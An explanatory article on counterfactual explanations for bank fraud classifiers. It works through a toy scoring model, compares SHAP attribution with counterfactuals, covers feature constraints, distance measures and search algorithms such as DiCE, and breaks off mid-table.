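# Counterfactual explanations for bank fraud classifiers: what they show a reviewer and where they mislead

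## How a bank's model flags a payment, and what a counterfactual explanation says about it

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a case for an automated decision to go the other way. In the textbook example, a bank rejects a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have lent at £45,000. Banks also use a statistical model to estimate how likely each card purchase or transfer is to be fraudulent, and they stop or hold those with the highest estimates. For a stopped payment, a counterfactual explanation lists changes to what the bank recorded about it, such as a familiar phone in place of a new one, that would have resulted in the payment going through.

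Counterfactual explanations are riskier to share in fraud detection than in lending. A refused borrower usually wants to know what to change before applying again, and the bank has little reason to hide it. But the person behind a stopped payment may be a thief, who could use the same information to get another payment through.

### From the payment to the decision

A card purchase leaves little time for any of this. *Opportunities in Real Time Fraud Detection* (Mill, Garn and colleagues, 2023) traces the request from the retailer to the retailer's bank, the card network and finally the bank that issued the card, whose answer returns by the same route. The round trip typically takes under two seconds, and everyone along the route may run their own checks. For instant transfers, banks in the euro area must by law finish within ten seconds, and the money-laundering detector in *KONTOGRAPH*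 (2026) operates under that rule.

The bank first turns the payment into features, the model's inputs. Some come straight from the payment message, such as the amount, the currency and the type of merchant. Others depend on the customer's history, such as whether this device has paid from this account before, or how much the customer has spent in the past 24 hours. The last of these is a velocity feature, one computed over recent payments. European rules on customer authentication have made much more data available. Retailers used to send the issuing bank fewer than ten variables per transaction, according to Mill and colleagues, and the newer standards provide for over a hundred.

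The bank trains the model on past payments that it knows to be fraudulent or genuine. The model uses a payment's features to compute a fraud score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank flags the payment if its score reaches a threshold. Many systems have two thresholds. Under the rule in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), the bank approves payments that score below the lower threshold, declines those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest, which fall in the review band, to a person.

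The thresholds depend on staffing as much as on risk. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) explains that fraud teams can investigate only so many payments before the money leaves. A bank therefore wants to know how much more fraud a new model finds at the same number of alerts. On wire transfers, a JPMorganChase model found more fraud without more alerts.

A bank's decision system consists of the model and its thresholds, rules and manual overrides. Mill and colleagues expect fixed rules to keep screening out the most common frauds while machine learning does most of the analysis, and an analyst can overrule both. This matters for explanations because a change that brings the score under the threshold does not release a payment that a fixed rule would still block. Deployment can also affect alerts. In *KONTOGRAPH*, converting the model to another format for live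 use shifted 12% of them.

### What the numbers look like over a day

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores 4.2 million card payments a day, or about 49 a second, using 87 features for each. The model is an XGBoost ensemble, which adds up the outputs of 250 small decision trees. The bank has 200 milliseconds per payment to compute the features, score them and produce any explanation. If the score passes the threshold, the system either blocks the payment automatically or queues it for an analyst, depending on the payment's value and how far the score exceeds the threshold. The system is a representative profile rather than a particular live deployment, as the paper acknowledges among its limitations, although it also describes the system as in use at a European retail bank. The figures are therefore plausible values, not measurements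 from a bank.

The reported fraud rate is 0.08%, with a precision of 0.71 (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and a recall of 0.83 (the share of frauds that the system flags). The system's other rates can be calculated from these three figures.

| Per day | Working | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 0.08% of 4.2 million | 3,360 |
| Frauds caught | 0.83 × 3,360 | about 2,790 |
| Frauds missed | 3,360 − 2,790 | about 570 |
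| Flags | 2,790 ÷ 0.71 | about 3,930 |
| False positives (genuine payments flagged) | 3,930 − 2,790 | about 1,140 |

The system flags only about one genuine payment in 3,700, but 29% of the flags an analyst reviews are wrong.

The fraud rate used here may also be too high. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), puts card fraud at between 0.014% and 0.016% of card payments by number in each half-year from 2022 to 2024, about a fifth of the Valencia figure. At 0.015%, the same bank would see about 630 frauds a day. If its model separated fraud from genuine payments as well as before, it would catch about 520 of them and still raise about 1,140 false positives, because the number of genuine payments would barely change. Precision would fall to about 31%, so about two in three flags, and the explanations attached to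 them, would concern honest customers.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Nobody can follow 250 trees by eye. A toy model with five features shows the same steps:

z = −6 + 0.003 × (amount in £) + 0.001 × (£ spent in 24 hours) + 0.5 × (payments in 24 hours) + 1.5 × (new payee) + 2.0 × (new device)

Both 24-hour figures include the payment being decided on. "New payee" and "new device" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probability of fraud is 1/(1 + e^−z), which is always between 0 and 1. The bank flags the payment when z is 0 or more, meaning the probability is at least one half.

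Suppose a customer's account sends £900 to someone it has never paid, from a phone the bank has never seen. It is the third payment in 24 hours and brings the day's spending to £1,300. Then z = −6 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.0, the probability of fraud is 0.95, and the bank flags the payment.

This payment looks like the work of a thief who has got into the account, but it also looks like a customer who has bought a new phone and is paying a deposit to a landlord. Such thefts are fairly common. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body, counted 37,646 cases of remote banking fraud in 2025, with losses of £104.4 million, or roughly £2,800 a case.

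The toy model is simpler than a real one. Its weights are all positive, so raising a feature can only raise the score. Its features also don't interact, so a new device adds 2.0 whoever the payee is. Neither property holds in general for an ensemble of trees.

### Reason codes and feature attribution

Banks were explaining fraud scores well before anyone offered them counterfactual explanations. In *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, a patent that the American firm HNC Software filed in 1992, Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues describe a neural network that scores card transactions and can also output "reason codes" for the inputs that most affected the score. The analyst's screen, which would look familiar today, shows the fraud score, the reasons, and the account's transactions over the past week and the past six months. In the slowest version, the bank scored the day's transactions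 in a batch at night, so it could stop only later fraudulent purchases.

HNC later became part of FICO, the credit-scoring company, which still sells the descendant of that system as Falcon. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes how the software produces its reason codes. During training, the software sorts the values of each input into bins and records the typical scores of payments in each bin. For each new payment, the software looks up the bin for each input and gives as reasons the inputs whose bins best match the payment's score. *Fast explanations of scored observations* (Titan, 1998), another HNC patent, describes a table of this sort that uses percentile bins.

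Reason codes are an early form of feature attribution, which splits a score into a contribution from each feature. Two methods now dominate, and both work on any model.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from a default payment, switches the features one at a time to the real payment's values, and records how much the score changes with each switch. Because the change can depend on the order of switching, SHAP averages over all possible orders. With 87 features there are too many orders to compute, so general-purpose versions sample them. Tree ensembles allow a faster method that is still exact, and Mestre and colleagues put its running time at under 50 milliseconds per payment.

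In the toy model, let the default be an ordinary payment of £100, the only one that day, to a known payee from a known device. Its z is −5.1, which gives a fraud probability of about 0.6%. Because the features do not interact, the order in which we change them makes no difference, and each feature's contribution to z is its weight times the difference between its value and the default value.

| Feature | Flagged payment | Ordinary payment | Contribution to z |
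|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £900 | £100 | 2.4 |
| New device | yes | no | 2.0 |
| New payee | yes | no | 1.5 |
| Spent in 24 hours | £1,300 | £100 | 1.2 |
| Payments in 24 hours | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 8.1, which raises z from −5.1 to 3.0. The amount contributes the most, but only when compared with that default. If the ordinary payment were £500, the amount would contribute 1.2 and rank third, behind the device and the payee.

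LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the payment, scores them all, fits a simple linear model to the results and reports the largest coefficients. FICO compared LIME with its own reason codes on a sample of high-scoring fraud cases. The two gave the same top three reasons in 11% of cases and shared two of the three in 53%. In one case LIME attributed the score to PIN declines on a card that had had none. FICO sells the rival product and its own experts did the judging, so the verdict in its favour should be treated with some caution. The PIN explanation need not be a mistake, because LIME measures the model's sensitivity to each feature, and a model can be very sensitive to PIN declines even when a payment has none. That sensitivity doesn't tell an analyst what was odd about the payment.

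### The counterfactual for the £900 payment

Attribution divides a model's score among its features, while a counterfactual explanation identifies changes to the features that would change the decision. The two methods can point to different features. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) give an example in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, with three yes/no features, all set to 1, and a system that acts when the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. The score is 22, and SHAP gives A₃ a weight of 10 and the other two features 6 each. Setting A₃ to 0 leaves a score of 2, so the system still acts. The decision changes only if both A₁ and A₂ are set to 0, so A₃ has no effect on the decision despite having the largest weight.

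An early version of counterfactual explanation appears in David Martens and Foster Provost's 2014 work on classifying documents, where an explanation was a set of words whose removal would change the document's class. Most people cite a later version, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were writing about European data protection law and wanted an explanation that a company could give people without disclosing how its model works. Their counterfactual explanation states the values the variables had when the model returned its score, and other values that would have produced a different score had everything else stayed constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving what philosophers call the closest possible world. They left open how to measure closeness, and thought that several different counterfactuals would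 often be more useful than the single nearest one.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues count a set of features as an explanation if changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. If C is the decision system, I is the payment, and I′(E) is the payment after the features in E have taken their alternative values, then E explains the decision when C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I) and C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ within E.

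The toy payment has an explanation of this kind in its device and its payee.

| Device | Payee | z | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | new | 3.0 | 0.95 | flagged |
| known | new | 1.0 | 0.73 | flagged |
| new | known | 1.5 | 0.82 | flagged |
| known | known | −0.5 | 0.38 | passes |

Making only the device or only the payee a known one would not have been enough to clear the payment, but changing both brings z to −0.5 and the payment goes through. The counterfactual does not include the amount, although it ranked first in the attribution.

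The payment has other counterfactuals too. It would also have gone through with a known device and an amount of £500. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a similar case from card fraud, a purchase abroad at a casino, where removing either the foreign location or the casino might lift the flag. A person or a search algorithm has to choose which counterfactual to show.

People also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a certain income and account balance would have been enough, and naturally assumes that more of both would be enough too. With a complex model, that can be false. In the toy model, all the weights are positive, so it would be safe to assume that an £800 payment from the known device to the known payee also passes. With 250 trees,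 that is a guess until somebody scores the £800 payment, unless the bank has built the model so that a smaller amount can never raise the score.

### Who reads it, and what they take it to mean

Three people may use this explanation. An analyst with a queue has to decide whether to release the £900. An auditor, perhaps from a regulator, arrives months later and wants to reconstruct why the bank blocked this payment and others like it. The customer wants the money to move, and will often hear the reason second-hand from a call-centre agent. Wachter and colleagues designed their counterfactuals to help people like the customer understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, but the analyst and the auditor have other needs.

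Mestre and colleagues rate counterfactuals five out of five for being easy to understand and to act on, but two out of five for auditability. They based these ratings on the literature and expert judgement, not on trials with analysts or customers. A counterfactual also takes about 100 milliseconds to generate, which is half the time available for a payment. The researchers therefore recommend SHAP for every payment, and counterfactuals only for the 2–5% of blocked payments that they expect to reach a dispute or an analyst. At about 3,930 flags a day, that is at most about 200 counterfactuals.

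All three readers are prone to confuse what would change the score, what a person could do about it, and whether the payment was fraud.

The bank can find out what would change the model's score by editing the payment record and scoring it again. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that this makes causes inside a computer system much easier to establish than causes in nature.

Working out what the customer could do is harder. They cannot give a new phone a history with the bank, but paying from a laptop they have used with the bank before might work, if they have one. Real actions also tend to change several features at once, while the definition of a counterfactual holds all the other features constant.

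A counterfactual cannot show whether the payment was fraud. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements need not reflect reality, and give the example of somebody who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. It may be true that this believer would have trusted a Leo less, but that is not evidence about Capricorns. In the toy model, the thief and the tenant with the new phone have identical records, so they get the same score of 3.0 and the same advice about a known device and a known payee. In the Valencia profile, about 1,140 of the day's flags fall on people like the tenant, and a counterfactual for any one of them would describe the model as accurately as a counterfactual for a thief.

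## Setting up the question: which decision to reverse and which features may change

The counterfactual for the £900 payment changed the device and the payee to known ones. This result depended on choices made before the search: the bank had a single threshold at a probability of one half, the device and the payee could both change, and nobody had specified how to compare a £750 cut in the amount with a switch of phone. Different choices would give the same payment a different explanation from the same model.

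### The decision to reverse

Suppose the toy bank adds a second threshold. It now blocks payments with a fraud probability of 0.9 or more, approves those below 0.5 and sends the rest to an analyst. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to z = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the bank blocks the £900 payment, which has a z of 3.0. Someone who asks what would have changed this decision could mean several things.

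| Change wanted | z must be below | Changes that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Block to review | 2.20 | known device (z = 1.0), or known payee (z = 1.5) |
| Block to approve | 0 | known device and known payee (z = −0.5) |
| Probability under 0.3 | −0.85 | known device, known payee and an amount of £750 |

If 0.9 were the bank's only threshold, the known device alone would have cleared the payment. At 0.5 it does not.

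Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated lending system built on real loan data. When they let only the loan amount and the applicant's income change, one refused applicant had two explanations, a smaller loan or a higher income. They then made the bank stricter by lowering its threshold 2.5 percentage points, and the applicant needed both changes. SHAP gave each feature a weight of 0.5 in both cases, so no one could have told from the weights alone that the bank had become stricter.

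A customer whose payment was blocked will naturally ask what would have got it approved. A counterfactual that changes the block to a review suits an auditor who wants to know why the bank stopped a payment before anyone had looked at it. For a payment already in the review band, the analyst wants to know what would have let it through without review. A target probability is useful when somebody wants a margin, because a counterfactual that only just clears the threshold may fail on a slightly different payment. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (Navas-Palencia, 2021) gives separate formulations for reversing a yes/no decision and for reaching a chosen probability, such as cutting the risk of default from 0.6 to 0.4.

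A bank should state the target as a limit, such as any probability below 0.5, rather than as a value to get close to. Wachter and colleagues penalise the squared gap between the new score and the target, which pulls the search towards the target from either side. When they searched for changes that would bring a patient's diabetes risk to 0.5, their method returned records that scored 0.51. The difference hardly matters when describing a health risk, but a bank with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag a payment that scored 0.51.

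The decision may also depend on more than the score, as it does in the system that Mestre and colleagues describe. Suppose the toy bank, with its single threshold at 0.5, blocked flagged payments of £500 or more and sent smaller ones to review. Cutting the £900 payment to £499 would then send it to review even though its score stayed above the threshold. A search that used only the score would miss this change.

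The same method also works on payments the bank approved. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the smallest change that would have led to the refusal of an accepted loan application, and treat its size as a safety margin. A fraud team could use this to see how close a missed fraud came to being caught.

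### Which features may change

Nobody can change an account's age or the fraud reports already on it, so a counterfactual that changes them gives the customer nothing to act on. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a man whom a system warns about his risk of a heart attack. It may be true that the system would not have warned a woman, but knowing this is of little use to him. Their method assigns each change a cost, which can be practically infinite for such features. Other methods hold these features fixed.

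Most published examples of sorting features into fixed and changeable come from lending, and they do not always agree. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) uses home-equity loan applications with 23 features. It fixes three of them, including the months since the applicant's oldest account opened, because applicants do not control them directly, and lets the rest change. Mc Grath and colleagues, who use data from the same source, regard the number of recent missed payments as history that a recommendation should not change, but the 2020 paper lets it vary.

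Some features can move in only one direction, such as Navas-Palencia's example of education, which can rise but not fall. In fraud detection, the direction often depends on how much time the question allows. At the moment of payment, the two earlier payments in the toy customer's 24-hour window are fixed. If the customer may wait a day, those payments drop out of the window, and the same £900 payment has a count of 1 and a 24-hour spend of £900. Then z = −6 + 2.7 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 1.6, a probability of 0.83, and the bank still flags the payment.

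The three readers need the features sorted differently. The table gives one reasonable version, which adds account age and past fraud reports to the toy model's features.

| Feature | Analyst | Auditor | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | may change | may change | may fall |
| Device | may change | may change | may switch to one the bank knows |
| Earlier payments in the window | may change | may change | may only drop out with time |
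| Past fraud reports | may change | may change | fixed |
| Account age | fixed | may change | fixed |

The analyst's column has more open features than the customer's because an analyst can check the record for errors. If the payment would have passed without the fraud report, the analyst has reason to check whether someone attached the report to the wrong account. Wachter and colleagues count guiding such checks among the main uses of counterfactuals. Account age is rarely in doubt, so leaving it open would mostly produce explanations that the analyst cannot follow up.

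An auditor's search should allow every feature to change, including those that a bank would rather not discuss. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school example, a network predicts first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. When the search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction, it changed the race of the Black students but not of the white students. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the prediction depended on it, but one that doesn't is not evidence that race was irrelevant. If the bank fixes the sensitive features beforehand, no counterfactual can change them, so this evidence cannot appear. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, treat this as a way for a provider to hide what its model relies on. They add that the restriction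 need not make the explanations look worse, and the algorithm may even return better-scoring ones because it has less to search.

Choosing which features may change affects what an explanation discloses as well as how useful it is. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that counterfactual explanations highlight some features and withhold others. By fixing a feature, the bank decides to withhold it from every such explanation.

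Sorting the features also requires knowing what they are. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, used a public set of card payments whose providers had masked many of the columns for security. They kept 24 of its 433 features, choosing ones that came with some description. A bank knows what its own columns mean, but an outside reviewer may receive only masked names such as "id-1", which don't show whether a customer could change the feature.

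### Features that move together

The toy payment's amount enters the model twice, once directly and once within the 24-hour spend. A search that treats the two as separate can change one and leave the other alone. Suppose it lowers the amount and keeps the 24-hour spend at £1,300:

z = −6 + 0.003 × 0 + 1.3 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 0.3

Even a payment of £0 has a fraud probability of 0.57, and the bank flags it. A reviewer who saw this would conclude that the amount could not have changed the decision.

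But the record is impossible. The customer's two earlier payments came to £400, so a payment of £0 would have left the 24-hour spend at £400. If A is the amount, the spend must be 400 + A, and then:

z = −6 + 0.003A + 0.001(400 + A) + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = −0.6 + 0.004A

This is below zero whenever A is below £150, so the bank would have let the same customer send £149 to the same new payee from the same new phone.

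In general, if a prime marks the changed payment, the spend S and the count N must satisfy:

S′ − A′ = S − A and N′ = N

The first equation holds the earlier spending constant at £400. The second holds the number of payments constant, because a smaller payment is still a payment. Both equations follow from how the bank computes the features, so they involve no theory about how customers behave. This distinguishes them from the causal links between what a person does and what the bank then records.

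A real system has more of these links. Mestre and colleagues describe counts and total spending over one hour, 24 hours and seven days, measured against the customer's own history. Changing the amount changes all three spending features, so the first equation must hold for each window. If the model uses the ratio of a window's spending to the customer's usual spending B, that ratio changes by (A′ − A)/B. Each longer window contains the shorter ones, so the one-hour total cannot exceed the 24-hour total. If the customer waits until an earlier payment leaves a window, that window's count and spending must both fall.

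These equations assume that the windows include the payment being scored, as they do in the toy model. Some banks might count only earlier payments. The 24-hour spend would then be £400 whatever the amount of the scored payment, and holding that spend constant would be correct. A reviewer cannot tell from a feature's name which payments it includes.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat features as independent because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and because errors in a person's data may well be independent of one another. The second reason is somewhat persuasive for an analyst looking for a mistake in the record. Neither justifies ignoring the link between amount and spending, since the bank already has the formula. Some search methods penalize unusual combinations of features, but a penalty only makes the search less likely to return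 an impossible record, while enforcing the formula rules it out.

Leaving out the link also distorts counterfactuals that do clear the threshold. For the £900 payment from a known device, with z = 1.0, the amount has to fall below £567 if the spend stays at £1,300, but only below £650 if the spend is linked to the amount. An unlinked search would overstate the necessary cut by £83, and the record it returned would still pass when the bank scored it again.

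If a bank's software cannot take such equations, the bank can check each result afterwards. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) describes a test of whether any permitted action leads from the original record to a proposed counterfactual. This test rejects the £566 payment with its unchanged £1,300 of spending. It does not find the valid £649 payment, and a valid counterfactual may exist even if the test rejects every proposal.

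Sometimes no allowed change will reverse the decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) covers models that, like the toy, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. It proves that everyone can reach the other decision if at least one feature with nonzero weight can rise or fall without limit. A payment's amount cannot fall below zero, so the guarantee does not apply here. In the unlinked search, the amount would have to go below minus £100, and software without a floor at zero could return such an amount. The paper also shows how one fixed feature can leave a person with no way to reach the other decision. Suppose approval takes d points, each of d changeable features is worth one point, and a fixed feature takes away more than one point. Anyone with the fixed feature falls short even after changing everything else. A past fraud report with a large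 enough weight would leave a customer in the same position.

### How to measure closeness

Several altered versions of a payment would usually cross the threshold, and a distance measure determines which is closest to the original. Pounds, counts and yes/no answers have no common unit, so the measure has to convert them to a common scale.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

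d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of its values from their own median, calculated over many payments. For payments of £20, £40, £60, £100 and £900, the median is £60 and the distances are £40, £20, £0, £40 and £840, so the MAD is £40. The standard deviation is about £339, almost entirely because of the £900 payment. Payment amounts often include a few very large values, so the MAD is a steadier measure of their spread.

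Their law-school data show how much the scaling matters. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With unscaled squared distances, the nearest record with an average prediction was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and almost the same exam score. Dividing by the standard deviation made it a white student with 3.4 and 33.4, and the MAD version gave 3.3 and 33.5. The first answer is absurd. Grades cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling, a large change in grades added little to the distance.

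On fraud data, however, the MAD can be zero, which makes the formula divide by zero. Most payments come from a known device, so the median of "new device" is 0, and so is the median distance from it. The same happens with "new payee" if most payments go to known payees. The bank has to choose another scale for these features, and that choice can determine the result. Navas-Palencia offers the feature's range as an alternative. A yes/no change then always counts as 1, while a £750 cut counts as 0.075 if amounts run up to £10,000.

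Categories such as merchant type need their own rule for measuring change, because merchant codes are labels and subtracting one from another means nothing. Software often replaces the label with a column of 0s and 1s for each type, but moving from one type to another then changes two columns and may count double. The search can also return fractions. Wachter and colleagues' first attempt gave the student above a race of −0.3. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. That is quick for two values but slow for hundreds of merchant types. The simplest rule is to count any change of category as 1, though a move from a supermarket to a bakery then counts the same as a move from a supermarket to a casino.

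Another approach counts how many features change and ignores by how much. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (Ruiz-Torrubiano, 2024) puts a hard limit on that number because a counterfactual with many changes is difficult to read. Scaled distances do not guarantee short explanations. When Mc Grath and colleagues used the MAD measure on 5,000 loan applications with 22 features, the average counterfactual for a neural network changed almost nine features. For boosted trees, the kind of model in Mestre and colleagues' fraud system, the average was 1.5. Giving more weight to the features that best separate good loans from bad lowered the neural network's average only to 8.3.

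These measures can give different results for the £900 payment. The table lists four changed versions of it that would pass at a threshold of 0.5. The 24-hour spend is linked to the amount, and the two count as one change. A switch of device or payee counts as 1. The last two columns show the distance if the MAD of amounts is £200 and if it is £400.

| Changed payment | Features changed | Distance, MAD £200 | Distance, MAD £400 |
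|---|---|---|---|
| £149, new device, new payee | 1 | 3.76 | 1.88 |
| £900, known device, known payee | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| £649, known device, new payee | 2 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| £524, new device, known payee | 2 | 2.88 | 1.94 |

The £149 payment is the closest if distance is the number of features changed. With a MAD of £200, the closest is the £900 payment from a known device to a known payee, and with a MAD of £400 it is the £649 payment from a known device. The MAD depends on which payments the bank includes, so a bank could get £200 from its card purchases and £400 from its transfers. If the 24-hour spend counts as a separate feature, the £149 payment changes two features and ties with the £900 one, so the bank needs a rule for breaking ties.

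Hinns and colleagues show how a provider could exploit this. Their example has five valid counterfactuals for a woman refused a loan. If distance is the number of features changed, the closest counterfactual raises her income and changes her gender to male. If a scaled distance is used, the closest one gives her a slightly higher income, a permanent job and one more year of age, and it ranks first by 1.025 to 1.044. Both measures are respectable, so a lender that would rather not mention gender can look at all five, choose the second measure and report the counterfactual it ranks first as the closest.

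### What to ask the bank for

The defence against this is to have the bank write down its choices before it generates any explanations. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to go further and agree shared standards for fields such as banking, covering the distance measure, the limits on which features may change and the method of search. In the meantime, a reviewer can ask for a page that answers these questions:

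1. Which decision does the explanation reverse, and what thresholds and routing rules applied when the bank scored the payment? For the toy payment, the answer might be block to approve, with approval below 0.5.
2. Which features may change, which may not, and which may move in only one direction? The bank should give a reason for each fixed feature and say which reader the list is for.
3. Which features does the bank compute from others, and by what formula? The answer should say whether the velocity windows include the current payment.
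4. How does the bank measure distance? This covers the scale for each feature and the payments used to set it, the treatment of yes/no features and categories, any limit on the number of changes, and the rule for ties.
5. What search method did the bank use, with what random seeds and how many evaluations? Hinns and colleagues advise against stating the effort as a time limit, because the result would then depend on the computer.
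6. How far does the explanation hold? *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that the provider state which further changes would leave a counterfactual valid and which might undo it. Its sample card tells a loan applicant that any savings above a stated sum will do as long as they do not open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision. For the £900 payment with a known device and a known payee, the card would say that any amount below £1,025 passes, provided that the two earlier payments still total £400.

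## Finding the counterfactual: the algorithms and their results on fraud data

Once the bank has chosen the decision to reverse, the features that may change and the distance measure, an algorithm has to find the changed payment. The main algorithms differ in how much access to the model they need. Some need its gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each feature changes. Banks often use boosted trees for fraud detection, and these have no useful gradient. Other algorithms only need to score payments with the model, and exact methods need access to every tree in it.

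### Gradient descent on a loss

Wachter and colleagues reduce the search to making one number, the loss, as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original payment, x′ the changed one, f(x′) its fraud probability, y′ the target probability and d the distance. The first term shrinks as the score nears the target, the second grows as the payment moves away from the original, and λ sets their relative weight. Gradient descent repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the loss fastest, until no small change lowers it further. If the result misses the target, the program raises λ and runs again. Each run returns one payment, which can vary with the starting point.

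The toy model has a gradient, so the method runs on it. Suppose that only the amount of the £900 payment may change, that the 24-hour spend follows it, that £200 counts as one unit of distance, and that the target is 0.4, a little below the threshold of 0.5. Starting from £900, the search ends in these places:

| λ | Amount where the search stops | Fraud probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | £900 | 0.95 | flagged |
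| 26 | £146 | 0.496 | passes |
| 50 | £100 | 0.45 | passes |
| 100 | £75 | 0.43 | passes |

The right answer is just under £150. At λ = 24 the search stays at £900, where the probability curve is nearly flat at 0.95. A small cut in the payment barely lowers the score, and the distance term outweighs the gain. A payment of £154 would have a much lower loss (4.0 against 7.3), but the search can't reach it in small steps because the loss rises before it falls. That payment would also still be flagged. At large λ the search overshoots, because the squared term pulls the score all the way to 0.4. Raising λ in small steps gets close to the right answer but takes many runs.

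The method works even less well on boosted trees. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its split values, so cutting a payment from £900 to £899 usually changes nothing, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Software can estimate a slope by changing features slightly and scoring the payment again, but *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) identifies this as a computational bottleneck. Yes/no features can again come out as fractions, such as a value of 0.98 for whether the device is new.

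### Several counterfactuals at once

One attraction of a loss is that researchers can add terms to it. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, searches for k counterfactuals together and rewards them for differing from one another. As Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz (2025), in *DiCE-Extended*, set it out with the default weights, the loss is:

(penalty for missing the target decision) + 0.5 × (average distance from x) − 1.0 × det(K)

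K is a k × k matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(1 + the distance between counterfactuals i and j). Its determinant, det(K), is 0 when two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 when all of them are far apart.

With two counterfactuals, det(K) is 1 − K₁₂². The £149 payment with the new device and payee and the £900 payment with a known device and payee are 5.76 units apart, so K₁₂ = 1/6.76 = 0.148 and det(K) = 0.98. Their average distance from the original is 2.88, and the last two terms of the loss come to 1.44 − 0.98 = 0.46. A more similar pair, £900 and £880 both with a known device and payee, is closer to the original on average (2.05), but det(K) is only 0.17 and the two terms come to 0.85. DiCE therefore ranks the varied pair higher, and that pair would also give a reviewer more information.

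Making DiCE's counterfactuals more varied can make them less valid. When Bakir and colleagues tested models on DiCE's counterfactuals for credit, income and reoffending data, random forests kept perfect accuracy, but the accuracy of neural networks fell, especially on the credit data, which had the most features. For models without gradients, the DiCE software offers random sampling, a genetic algorithm or a lookup in the training data. A bank with an XGBoost model has to use one of these, so it does not minimise the loss above in the way the formula suggests.

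### Searching for the smallest set of features

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a gradient-free search. It needs a replacement value for each feature, chosen to remove any evidence of fraud the feature carries. For a purchase abroad, the replacement could be the cardholder's home country, and for a casino purchase, it could be the type of merchant the cardholder uses most.

The algorithm keeps a list of feature sets, ordered by the score the payment gets when those features take their replacement values. It takes the lowest-scoring set and checks whether the payment is still flagged. If it is, the algorithm adds each remaining feature to the set separately and puts the resulting sets on the list, except any that contain an explanation it has already found. If the payment passes, the algorithm checks every smaller subset and records the smallest that also works. It stops when the list is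 empty or, by default, after 30 rounds.

For the toy payment, the replacement values are an amount of £60, a known device and a known payee. The earlier payments stay fixed, so changing the amount to £60 also changes the 24-hour spend to £460.

| Round | Features replaced | z | Outcome | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.00 | flagged | lists each feature alone |
| 2 | amount | −0.36 | passes | records an explanation |
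| 3 | device | 1.00 | flagged | lists device with payee |
| 4 | device and payee | −0.50 | passes | records an explanation |
| 5 | payee | 1.50 | flagged | has nothing left to add |

The set search shows that changing the amount alone is enough to change the classifier's decision, but £60 was only the replacement value. Testing amounts between £60 and £900 finds the limit. The two counterfactuals are then "under £150" and "known device and known payee", and the first holds only if the 24-hour spend falls with the amount.

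The replacement values affect the result as much as the distance measure does in other methods. If the bank had replaced the amount with £200, z would be 0.2, and changing the amount alone would no longer clear the payment. The search would then return three pairs: amount and device, amount and payee, and device and payee. Fernández-Loría and colleagues leave the choice of values to developers and domain experts, and doubt that one rule would suit every case. Their examples mostly use the average, which for a yes/no feature can be an impossible value, such as 0.05 for whether the device is new.

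When changes have assigned costs, the search first tries the sets that lower the score most per unit of cost. Its main weakness is that it may find no counterfactual. If the payment is still flagged after every feature has taken its replacement value, there may be none to find, and with many features the search may use up its 30 rounds before finding one.

### Why the largest SHAP contribution can mislead

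The same payment shows how much an attribution can differ from a counterfactual. The SHAP figures in the first section compared it with one ordinary payment of £100. The bank could instead compare it with an average over many payments: £60, with £120 spent over 24 hours in 1.5 payments, a 10% chance of a new payee and a 5% chance of a new device. This baseline has z = −4.70.

| Feature | Flagged payment | Typical payment | Contribution to z |
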